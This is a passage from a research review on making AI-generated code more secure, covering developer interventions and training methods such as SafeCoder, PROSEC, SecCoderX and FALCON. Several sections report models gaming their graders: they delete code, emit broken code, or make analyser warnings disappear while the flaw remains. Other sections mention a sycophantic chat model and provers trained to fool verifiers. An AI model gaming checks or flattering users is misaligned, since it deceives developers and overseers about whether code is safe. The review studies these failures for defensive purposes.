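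It is also unclear which part of the tool helped. Some participants saw secure versions in the comparison assistant and still chose insecure ones, and one said they didn't know what the safer function did. The explanations may have mattered more than having a choice of versions. When a pattern kept appearing in the comparison assistant's versions, five participants took that as a sign that it was correct, so more options can give false reassurance.

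HiLDe can help only if its list contains a secure option and the developer recognises it. In the task about opening files from one folder, participants often chose a function that handles ".." in a path. None chose the function that also follows symbolic links (entries that point to another location), so an attacker could still reach files outside the folder. One person using the comparison assistant fixed the whole problem after reading the documentation.

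If preference tuning on votes made the secure version much less probable, that version might no longer be among the alternatives that a tool like HiLDe considers.

### Showing where the model is unsure

A simpler tool could highlight code to which the model assigned a low probability. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 employees of a large technology company. Each person corrected three short Python programs written by Codex. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens to which the model had assigned the lowest probability, and one had highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. The researchers predicted these changes from the edits that nine other programmers made to the same code.

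People took 8.6 minutes on average with the predicted edits highlighted, 9.3 minutes without highlights and 9.6 minutes with the improbable tokens highlighted. Only the difference between the two kinds of highlighting was clearly significant (p = 0.003). The programs passed 50%, 38% and 30% of their tests respectively, but these differences could be due to chance. Many people reached the ten-minute limit. The researchers did not measure security.

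Highlighting improbable tokens can mark harmless code, because a model may give a token a low probability when several choices would work, as with the name of a new variable. Common code gets a high probability even if it is insecure, so the highlighting would probably miss the unsafe memory requests that Blain and Noiseux found.

Highlighting predicted edits would miss other flaws. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that companies could learn to predict edits from large records of programmers' behaviour. But programmers rarely change a flaw they haven't noticed, so these records, like acceptance data, don't show where unnoticed flaws are. The string-built student query might not be highlighted, and a developer might then assume it was safe.

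One exercise gives a small hint of this risk. The highlights covered the obvious error but not a rare case that the tests also missed. Three of the nine people who saw them submitted code that failed in that case. People in the other conditions made the same mistake about as often, but those with the highlights submitted sooner. The numbers are too small to show that the highlights made them careless.

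### Adding a delay or a required judgement

A cognitive forcing function makes people think at a point where they might otherwise accept an answer automatically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and planned pauses.

In the best-known experiment with AI, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some designs simply showed its suggestion with an explanation, while others made people think first, for instance by delaying the suggestion.

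When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the simple designs and 48% with the forcing designs (p = 0.003). They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simple designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People without any AI got 49% right on the same questions, so forcing undid only part of the harm from the AI's wrong answers. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with both kinds of design.

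Participants found the forcing designs somewhat more complex. Those who trusted or liked a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chooses an interface by how much users like it could therefore reject the one that prevents more mistakes, just as OpenAI's live trial favoured a flattering model.

Extra thinking time may help less with security. People could often solve the food problem themselves, but a developer who doesn't know that MD5 is outdated won't learn it by waiting ten seconds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding such steps only where people rely too much on the assistant, and warns that a compulsory comment could teach experienced reviewers to type meaningless text. It also notes that a change in the acceptance rate can't show whether people's judgement improved. Developers might also reject secure code more often,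 or stop using the tool.

### Warning developers about a flaw

Unlike a delay, a warning can give developers knowledge they lack. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) tested security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions and published guidelines for password storage. The researchers asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. In three of the four conditions, an assistant resembling ChatGPT was set up to suggest MD5.

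All three measures improved developers' awareness of security. But 32% of those who were warned still accepted a weak suggestion, wrongly believing it was secure, and many were confident in their choice. This experiment is more relevant than the highlighting and food experiments because it measured what developers did with insecure code. The 32% figure doesn't show how many people the warning stopped, since some would have rejected MD5 anyway. The warnings were also always right, which is rarely true of automatic warnings at work.

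Assistants sometimes warn developers without being asked. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) examined a collection of developers' conversations with ChatGPT and found 69 in which the assistant volunteered a remark about security. Most remarks were general, such as a reminder to keep users' privacy in mind. In 14 of the 69, the user asked more about security. One user learned that prepared statements (parameterised queries) prevent SQL injection, then had ChatGPT rewrite the code. Other users may have followed the advice without replying.

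### Asking for secure code

A team can also ask its developers for secure code at the start. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, randomly assigned 80 freelancers to four groups and had them build the registration feature of a Java website. Two groups received an extra sentence telling them to store the user's password securely. The freelancers in one group with this sentence and one group without it had to use an AI tool of their choice.

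Without the security sentence, 32 of the 40 first submissions stored passwords as plain text or in an easily reversible form, compared with 9 of 40 with it. The average security score, out of 7, rose from 1.3 to 4.0 among developers who had no instruction about AI and from 0.3 to 3.3 among those told to use it.

A reminder at the end also helped. The researchers asked the 41 developers with unprotected passwords to revise their work, and 35 did so. In the two groups that had not received the sentence, this raised the average scores to 5.2 and 3.4. Some developers who refused thought that Base64, a reversible way of encoding data, already protected the passwords. Such a reminder depends on someone noticing the problem, as the researchers did by inspecting every submission.

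The instruction may have worked so well because it named the specific danger. Jost and colleagues gave only a general reminder about security, and almost every program still lacked protection against forged requests. The two studies differ in other ways, but a developer can't act on a general reminder without knowing which protections the task needs.

Developers can also ask the assistant to make its code secure, but the results seem to conflict. Mousavi and colleagues took 38 saved Copilot chats from their experiment and added a final message to each: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices." On the connection task, Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 insecure protocol settings and the one program that would accept any certificate. It added the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases. In 45% of the remaining cases, it recommended the check or something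 close to it but left the code unchanged.

The same message helped much less with the OAuth programs. Copilot recommended protecting passwords and keys, but it couldn't remove a key that the developer had already put in the code. Its suggestions for storing login tokens, such as hidden files, offered weak protection. Its advice did not cover three other flaws, including the absence of PKCE, a safeguard that stops another program from using an intercepted login code.

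Blain and Noiseux gave five models a security instruction before the models wrote any code. Across 50 tasks, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% (162 of 250) to 60.8% (152 of 250). The change ranged from a 12-point drop for Mistral Large to a 2-point rise for Llama 3.3 70B. Memory flaws remained about as common, although the instruction mentioned the calculation error behind many of them.

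The model doesn't seem to explain the difference. Copilot ran on GPT-4o in Mousavi and colleagues' study, and GPT-4o improved by only 8 points in Blain and Noiseux's. The type of flaw probably matters more. Copilot could repair the protocol setting by changing one well-known value, whereas a safe memory request needs an extra check that most public C code leaves out.

The timing of a security request may also matter. One of Mousavi and colleagues' participants told Copilot at the start that it was a security expert, but its first answer still contained all three connection flaws. When the participant asked it to double-check the code, it fixed the certificate check. This is a single case, but it fits Blain and Noiseux's finding that models recognised many of their own vulnerable programs when asked to review them.

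The rest of the gap arises because Mousavi and colleagues counted individual flaws, while Blain and Noiseux counted programs with at least one flaw. By the second measure, the follow-up message would have made no difference to the OAuth programs, because they all still had at least one flaw.

Other results on prompts are also mixed. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a study by Kharma and colleagues of five models and four languages, in which prompts changed the types of weakness in the code but did not significantly reduce the number of weaknesses. It also reports that a general security reminder helped reasoning models on the BaxBench benchmark but not other models. Zhao and colleagues kept their security prompts simple, partly because they thought elaborate ones might make agents worse at writing working code.

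Developers can put standing instructions in a file that the assistant reads for every task. According to *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), an earlier study found security content in only 14.8% of 2,303 such files. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) found that about 4.4% of the instructions it classified concerned security. Some of these were precise, such as an instruction to use prepared statements against SQL injection, but some files contained secrets or contradictory rules.

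These studies describe what developers write in the files, so they don't show whether the files make code more secure. A written rule is also weaker than a technical control, because an agent told not to open a file of passwords can still open it unless a permission setting blocks it.

Existing code can influence what an agent writes, even without instructions. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* found that agents wrote more secure code when nearby code already dealt with the relevant vulnerability. Asking them to follow the project's conventions strengthened the effect. Secure code that dealt with unrelated vulnerabilities made little difference. A team could therefore fix an unsafe query by hand before asking an agent to write similar queries.

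### Having a second tool check the code

An assistant can run static analysis on its own code and send any warnings back to the model for repair. *ProdPilot* (2026) describes a study by Dolcetti and colleagues in which open models wrote C functions for 100 tasks. The models were poor at finding their own errors but repaired them well once a tool had identified them. *ProdPilot* also describes another method that reduced detected vulnerabilities by up to 33%, but flaws involving several functions or outside systems remained.

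If the same tool guides a repair and checks the result, a fall in detected vulnerabilities can overstate the improvement in security. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) warns that a model may rewrite code so that the warning disappears but the flaw remains. Checking the repair with a separate tool, or by attacking the running program, is a better test.

Static analysis also misses some flaws almost completely. Blain and Noiseux ran six established tools on code in which their own system had found vulnerabilities. The tools missed 88 of the 90 flaws that the system had proved exploitable, and caught the other two only through warnings about something else in the same code. The comparison favours Blain and Noiseux's system, because it includes only flaws that their system could find. But it shows that a clean report from the other tools is little evidence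 that code is free of this kind of memory error.

A language model can review code for flaws that fixed rules don't cover. Blain and Noiseux's self-review test can't show how many false alarms this would cause, and *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* reports that models' verdicts vary widely with the wording of the request. Neither source shows how developers respond to an AI review. They might ignore it or stop reviewing the code themselves.

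### Teaching developers

Better-trained developers might recognise flaws without help from a tool, but the evidence for this is weak. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, developers who reported security experience scored 1.95 out of 5 on average, and those without it scored 2.20. The difference was not significant in the main analysis. Among people who worked without AI, the two groups scored almost the same. Among those who used paid Gemini, developers without security experience scored higher, with an average of 2.68 against 2.00.

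Security courses may still be useful. The researchers counted anything from a short course to a job in IT security as experience, relied on developers' own reports and did not assign anyone to training. Gemini may also have helped developers who knew less, because they followed its advice more closely. One such developer said they trusted the code because they didn't know enough to tell whether it was insecure.

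Practical experience may help developers notice insecure suggestions more than courses do. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) surveyed developers about tools that suggest their next edit, and 81.1% reported seeing insecure suggestions. Junior security practitioners were overrepresented among those who hadn't noticed any, despite their training. *Tab, Tab, Bug* concludes that security knowledge helps only when developers have enough practical experience to apply it. But the survey relied on self-reports, and some respondents may have noticed no insecure suggestions because they received few.

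Training could also teach developers routines instead of facts. Developers in *From Preventive to Reactive* had invented several of their own, such as restricting what an agent may do, reusing prompts that mention security, and asking at the end whether any security concerns remained. The paper describes these routines as effective when developers used them, but the study had no comparison group. A trial that randomly assigned some developers to learn them would be fairly cheap.

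### Warning fatigue and false reassurance

Developers can learn to ignore a tool that warns too often. *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* (2025) cites a false-positive rate of 36.3% for Checkmarx's analyser on a public benchmark, while Veracode claims a rate below 1.1% for its own analyser on selected business code. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pieces of code are vulnerable and an analyser finds 70 of them. With a false-positive rate of 36.3%, it also flags about 327 secure pieces, so fewer than one in five warnings is correct. With a rate of 1.1%, it flags about 10 secure pieces, and seven in eight warnings are correct.

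Developers who see mostly false alarms have good reason to look less carefully at warnings, and they may then miss the real ones. Anthropic's paid testers may have shown similar fatigue with permission prompts. A language model can reduce false alarms by filtering the warnings. *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* reports that Semgrep's GPT-4 filter reduced analysts' work by 20%, but a filter can also remove correct warnings.

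A tool that finds nothing may cause the opposite problem by making developers trust the code more. Suppose developers normally keep 40 of every 100 insecure pieces of code, and a checker repairs 33 of the 100 before developers see them. Developers would then have to keep about 60% of the remaining 67, up from 40%, to cancel the benefit. But if the checker repairs only 2 of every 90 flaws, as with the proven flaws in Blain and Noiseux's test, keeping about 41% of the rest would cancel it, so almost any extra trust would be enough.

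The same problem can affect highlights, AI reviews and lists of alternatives, since developers may assume that the tool has covered everything important. Tools could reduce the problem by stating which kinds of flaw they checked for. A message such as "No SQL injection found; access control not checked" gives a developer less reason to stop looking for flaws than a green tick does, though none of the experiments here tested such a message.

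### The evidence for each measure

| Measure | Outcome measured | Size of effect | Cost | Strength of evidence on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained alternatives (*HiLDe*) | Vulnerabilities in finished code | 31% fewer | Tasks took about 30% longer | Moderate: controlled experiment, but only 18 people, mostly students |
| Highlighting improbable tokens (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Time and tests passed | No benefit | Possible distraction | None: security not measured |
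| Highlighting likely edits (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Time and tests passed | About 7% faster than no highlights (p = 0.066) | Needs records of programmers' edits | None: security not measured |
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Following wrong advice about food | 48%, against 64% with simple explanations | System seemed more complex | Indirect: good experiment, but not about code |
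| Warning about an insecure suggestion (Naiakshina and colleagues) | Acceptance of weak password storage | 32% still accepted it after a warning | Interrupts the developer | Limited: one flaw, and warnings that were always right |
| Telling developers to store passwords securely (Yardim and colleagues) | Security score out of 7 | 1.3 to 4.0, or 0.3 to 3.3 with an instruction to use AI | One sentence, but someone must know the danger | Strong for password storage, untested for other flaws |
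| Asking the assistant for a review afterwards (Mousavi and colleagues) | Individual flaws in the code | Fixed 13 of 14 protocol settings and 42% of missing server checks, but left major OAuth flaws | One extra request | Moderate for simple flaws; no developers saw the results |
| Security instruction beforehand (Blain and Noiseux) | Programs with a vulnerability | 64.8% to 60.8% | One instruction | Limited: 50 tasks, judged by the researchers' own tool |
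| Instruction files | Contents of the files | Unknown | Someone must maintain them | None: effect on code not measured |
| Static analysis with automatic repair (*ProdPilot*) | Detected vulnerabilities | Up to 33% fewer | False alarms and extra processing | Limited: the tool can miss flaws that remain |
| AI review of its own code (Blain and Noiseux) | Vulnerable programs recognised | 70 of 89 | Unknown number of false alarms | Weak: no secure programs for comparison |
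| Security experience, including courses (Jost and colleagues) | Security score out of 5 | No significant difference | Time for training | Weak: self-reported and not randomly assigned |

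## Changes to how models are trained

A change in training reaches everyone who uses the model, including people who never think about security, while a better prompt or interface helps only the developers who use it. Nearly all the research is about training models to write code with fewer flaws, but training could also make the remaining flaws easier for people to see.

### Learning from pairs of programs

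Ordinary instruction tuning made the models that He and colleagues studied only slightly more secure. Their own method, SafeCoder, mixes security examples into the same stage of training:

1. A filter searches 145 million GitHub commits for small changes whose messages suggest a security repair. CodeQL then checks that each repair really removed a weakness. Only 465 examples survived, and an older collection brought the total to 1,268.
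2. GPT-4 writes an instruction that fits both the vulnerable program and the repaired one, without mentioning security.
3. A text comparison marks the tokens that differ between the two programs, about 9% of them on average.
4. Training makes the marked tokens of the secure program more likely and those of the insecure program less likely.

In one example, both programs create an encryption key, but the secure one makes it 2,048 bits long and the insecure one only 1,024. The comparison marks just those numbers. Each program has its own penalty, summed over its marked tokens:

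secure program: −Σ log P(token)

insecure program: −Σ log(1 − P(token))

Suppose 2048 and 1024 are each a single token, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. The penalties are 0.92 and 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the penalties fall to 0.11 and 0.05. The rest of the program adds nothing to either penalty, so training focuses on the choice between the two numbers.

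After this training, 89% to 93% of the programs each of the six models wrote lacked the weakness that the task tested for. On average, this was 26 percentage points higher than after ordinary instruction tuning and 32 points higher than for the base models. Scores on the HumanEval programming exercises were one to three points lower than with ordinary tuning. When the researchers trained StarCoder-1B on every token instead of only the marked ones, 79.9% of its programs lacked the weakness, compared with 92.1% under the full method.

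SafeCoder seems to teach models particular repairs more than general caution. Mistral-7B improved by about ten points on types of weakness missing from the training data, but the other three models tested changed by between −4 and +1. The study used CodeQL both to help choose the training examples and to grade the results, so both steps could have missed flaws that CodeQL can't detect.

### Preference tuning with security as the preference

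SafeCoder is applied during instruction tuning, so a company with a finished model would have to return to that stage and repeat the later ones. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a round of preference tuning that a company can add at the end of training.

Fewer than 1% of ordinary programming requests led a model to write a detectable weakness, so Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku invent tasks likely to produce one. The model being trained attempts each task, a static analyser flags the vulnerable answers, and the same model repairs them when given a description of the problem. Each repaired program is then paired with the vulnerable version and labelled as preferred, whether or not a human rater would have noticed the difference.

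This training cut the share of vulnerable code from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B and from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini. The paper's headline figure, that its models are 25% to 35% more secure, compares them with models trained on SafeCoder's data, not with the original models.

A model trained only on such pairs may add protections where they don't belong. Xu and colleagues therefore included pairs from ordinary tasks that favor the plain program over the repaired one. When they kept only a tenth of these, the share of vulnerable code fell to about 6%, but the model passed only 15% of ordinary programming tests, compared with 43% originally. This model would have ranked first on a benchmark that measured only security.

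In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, preference tuning helped much less. DPO alone raised the models' security rates by 0.6 to 3.5 points, while training them to imitate the secure programs raised the rates by 13 to 17 points. Yin and colleagues attribute DPO's smaller gains to the weakness described earlier, that it need not make the preferred program more likely.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) blames the way DPO treats the whole program. A secure program and its insecure twin are nearly identical, so most of the tokens that DPO compares have nothing to do with security. The paper's method, localized preference optimization, compares only the tokens that differ:

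lead = β × (S_secure / length of secure answer − S_insecure / length of insecure answer)

penalty = −log σ(lead − γ) − α × R

Here S is the sum of the log-probabilities of an answer's marked tokens, and γ is the margin by which the secure answer should win. R, the log-probability of the secure answer's unmarked tokens, rewards the model for continuing to write the rest of the program properly, and α controls how much R counts.

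The researchers had GPT-4o write about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure answers, with explanations of each flaw and its repair. On one benchmark, 56.3% of StarCoder2-7B's programs had a security problem before training. Training the model to imitate the secure answers reduced this to 31.6%, ordinary DPO on the same pairs reduced it to 31.8%, and localized preference optimization reduced it to 11.4%. After localized preference optimization, the model also solved 38.9% of general programming exercises, up from 33.2%.

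Without the R term, the share of insecure code fell further, to 8.0%, but the programming score dropped to 27.4%. Models trained this way tended to write incoherent code or code that a computer can't parse, which an analyser may treat as secure. Even with the full method, Mistral-7B had a lower programming score than after imitation alone (28.7% compared with 37.1%).

These experiments show that the method behind preference tuning can improve security when something other than a casual vote determines which program is treated as better. They also show why results with the same method can differ so much: the pairs, the tokens and the extra terms all affect what the model learns.

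### A security reward for each new answer

Training pairs are fixed before training starts, whereas in online reinforcement learning the model keeps writing new code and receives a score for each attempt. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called SecCoderX, in which a second model, with 8 billion parameters, checks each program for the weakness that the task was designed to elicit.

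An empty file contains no vulnerabilities, so a security reward alone would invite the model to write nothing. SecCoderX also compares each program with the one the original model wrote for the same task. It gives 1 point for the right format, 2 for code judged secure and 1 for a length between 30% below and 50% above the original. It deducts 2 points for code that is less than half or more than one and a half times as long. For secure code, it then adds a bonus of 2 × length score × (1 + structural similarity), which can be negative. The formula gives these totals for three invented answers:

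| Answer | Format | Security | Length | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, suitable length, 80% similar structure | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Insecure, suitable length | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Empty | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −3 |

Leaving the flaw in place therefore earns a higher reward than deleting the program. But the reward does not measure whether the code works. The method assumes that a program resembling the original will work about as well.

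The researchers compared SecCoderX with the two earlier methods on two security benchmarks. They combined security and functionality into one score, so a secure program that does half of what it should counts as half a success. The table shows the average over both benchmarks.

| Model | Before | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% | 17.2% | 11.6% | 21.9% |
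| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% | 19.5% | 13.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% | 20.2% | 20.5% | 35.8% |

SafeCoder and ProSec lowered every model's score on this measure because so much of the code stopped working. SecCoderX raised every model's score, but by only 2 to 3.5 points. The paper's "approximately 10%" is the relative gain. On one of the two benchmarks, a language model judged whether the code worked. On the other, which uses real tests, CodeLlama's combined score fell slightly with SecCoderX.

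The reward model also makes many errors. On four collections of labelled code, 59% of the programs it flagged as vulnerable were vulnerable, and it missed 19% of the vulnerable ones. Wu and colleagues found that it still did better overall than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A single score for a whole program doesn't show which lines produced it. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher model to mark the tokens that make a program secure, and gives a bonus for each one. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, it spreads a penalty over the whole program.

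Qwen2.5-Coder-7B originally wrote secure, working code for 28.9% of C and C++ tasks. Training it to detect and repair flaws raised this to 32.7%. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate to 30.8% without token-level rewards, but raised it to 38.5% with them. The model's general programming scores did not fall. However, the published percentages fit a test of 52 tasks, in which case the whole improvement is five more tasks.

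### When the score improves and the code does not

Most of these methods depend on a static analyser or a learned judge, and a model can satisfy either without writing secure code. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) retested several methods with functional tests and more than one analyser. The analyser CodeQL rated 54.6% of SafeCoder's programs secure, but only 10.2% passed all the checks. Across the methods tested, 37% to 60% of the output did not work, and analysers were disproportionately likely to rate broken code secure. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that existing techniques often achieved their security gains by deleting the risky part of the program or producing irrelevant code.

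*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* found a similar gap without any training, when models received an analyser's warnings as they wrote. On one benchmark, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but a separate language-model judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two. On another benchmark, two analysers together flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. A training reward based on those analysers would have treated nearly all of these programs as secure.

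*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* tested this problem in reinforcement learning by comparing security rewards from a static analyser, a learned model and a system called FALCON. In FALCON, a language model writes scripts that try to exploit the new code. FALCON runs them, rejects any that fake a successful attack, and applies fixed rules to the record of what happened. A program loses its security reward only if that record shows a violation. Functional tests supplied the other half of every reward.

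The training reward rose in every case, but hidden tests gave very different results:

| Source of the security reward | Secure and working, 3B model | Secure and working, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned model | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| FALCON's attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |

With the smaller model, the first two rewards kept rising after results on the hidden tests started to fall. Adding FALCON to either of them worked better than any single reward, but combining the analyser with the learned model did not help. This is the best evidence here that running an attack is a safer basis for training than inspecting the code.

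Even so, FALCON can reward only what its scripts and rules cover. It could probably catch SQL injection, because a successful attack leaves an obvious trace. To catch the missing check in the medical records example, it would need information about which patient may read which file.

The models trained in all these experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how much the methods would improve a leading commercial model. FALCON did help larger models repair code they had already written, but that involved no training.

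### Helping people see the flaws that remain

Security training removes some flaws, and AI critics can help the people whose judgements guide training find others. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, describes CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. Contractors planted bugs in ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had found it in a review. People also compared critiques of the same code, and OpenAI used these comparisons to train the critic with RLHF.

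On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but reported more that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

In the earlier hypothetical vote, the secure program won a majority when more than about 17% of raters noticed the flaw. By pointing out the flaw to enough raters, a critic like this could make preference tuning reward secure code instead of insecure code.

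A written opinion could also mislead raters if it is wrong often enough. In the tests in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (the FALCON paper), GPT-5.2 judged security correctly only 61% of the time from the code alone, and it flagged about half of the secure cases as insecure. Its accuracy rose to 88% when it read a record of what the program did under attack. Showing raters a successful attack might therefore help them more than a written opinion, though the paper gave this evidence only to models.

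Models can also be trained to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and a larger model to write correct solutions that the small model would accept or, when told to, wrong solutions that would fool it. As training went on, people with limited time checked the helpful solutions more accurately but were worse at spotting the deliberately misleading ones, so the same process can produce more convincing mistakes.

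A security version would need reliable labels for which programs are secure, and these are much harder to obtain than the answers to school maths problems. It would also have to make missing protections visible, because clear, well-organised code can still lack the line that checks who owns a patient's record.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* trained models to write down the likely weakness and how to avoid it before writing the code. A developer could use these notes as a checklist, but the study measured only their effect on the model. The notes could also falsely reassure a developer if they sound confident but the code doesn't follow them.

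### Training against sycophancy

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and also changed its training. Its GPT-5 system card (2025) says the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a training reward. On OpenAI's own test, where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. This shows that a company can reduce sycophancy by measuring and penalising it, but the published result is not about code or security.

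For coding, the penalty has to depend on whether the developer is right. In the earlier MD5 example, agreement earned 0.6 and objections earned 0.5 on average. Deducting 0.2 for agreement would reduce its reward to 0.4, below that for objections. But if the same deduction applied to every request, the assistant would also learn to argue with developers whose plans are sound. A sycophancy reward for code therefore needs a judge that can assess security, which brings the difficulties described above.

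Companies can also give user approval less weight, as GitHub did when it stopped pursuing the highest possible acceptance rate. But an assistant trained less on approval can still write vulnerable code if none of its rewards measures security.

### What developers would do with a safer model

None of the studies of SafeCoder, ProSec, localized preference optimization, SecCoderX, token-level rewards or FALCON tested what developers accept. Their results concern only the first factor in the formula, the chance that the output is insecure. In the CriticGPT study and the mathematics experiment, people judged answers, but they weren't developers deciding whether to keep a suggestion in a project. Neither study focused on security flaws.

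The second factor, the share of flaws that developers miss, could rise even if developers check as carefully as before. In the review experiment by Braz and colleagues, 35% of reviewers missed the SQL injection and 79% missed the absent check for a negative quantity. Suppose an assistant writes 50 flaws of each type, and developers miss them at those rates. About 57 of the 100 flaws stay in the code. If training removes every SQL injection, about 40 of the remaining 50 stay. Training has then halved the number of flaws the assistant writes and cut the number in finished programs by less than a third, while the share that developers miss has risen from 57% to 79%.

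Developers might also check code less. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and much of the research comes from aviation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants were worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency mostly appears when several tasks compete for people's attention, that experts are also prone to it, and that simple practice does not prevent it. A developer who reviews an assistant's code while trying to finish a feature has to divide their attention in a similar way.

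The comparison is imperfect because an engine failure shows up on a gauge, while a developer may never learn that last month's code was vulnerable. Developers can't easily tell when an assistant starts writing more secure code, so the improvement alone may not change how much they trust it. They do notice when its code works more often, and may take that as a sign that the code is also secure. A company that advertises its security training could strengthen this impression.

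Developer complacency can cancel a small security gain more easily than a large one. If developers kept 40% of insecure outputs before the training, they would have to keep 80% afterward to cancel ProSec's gain for CodeLlama, but just under 46% to cancel SecCoderX's smaller gain for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.
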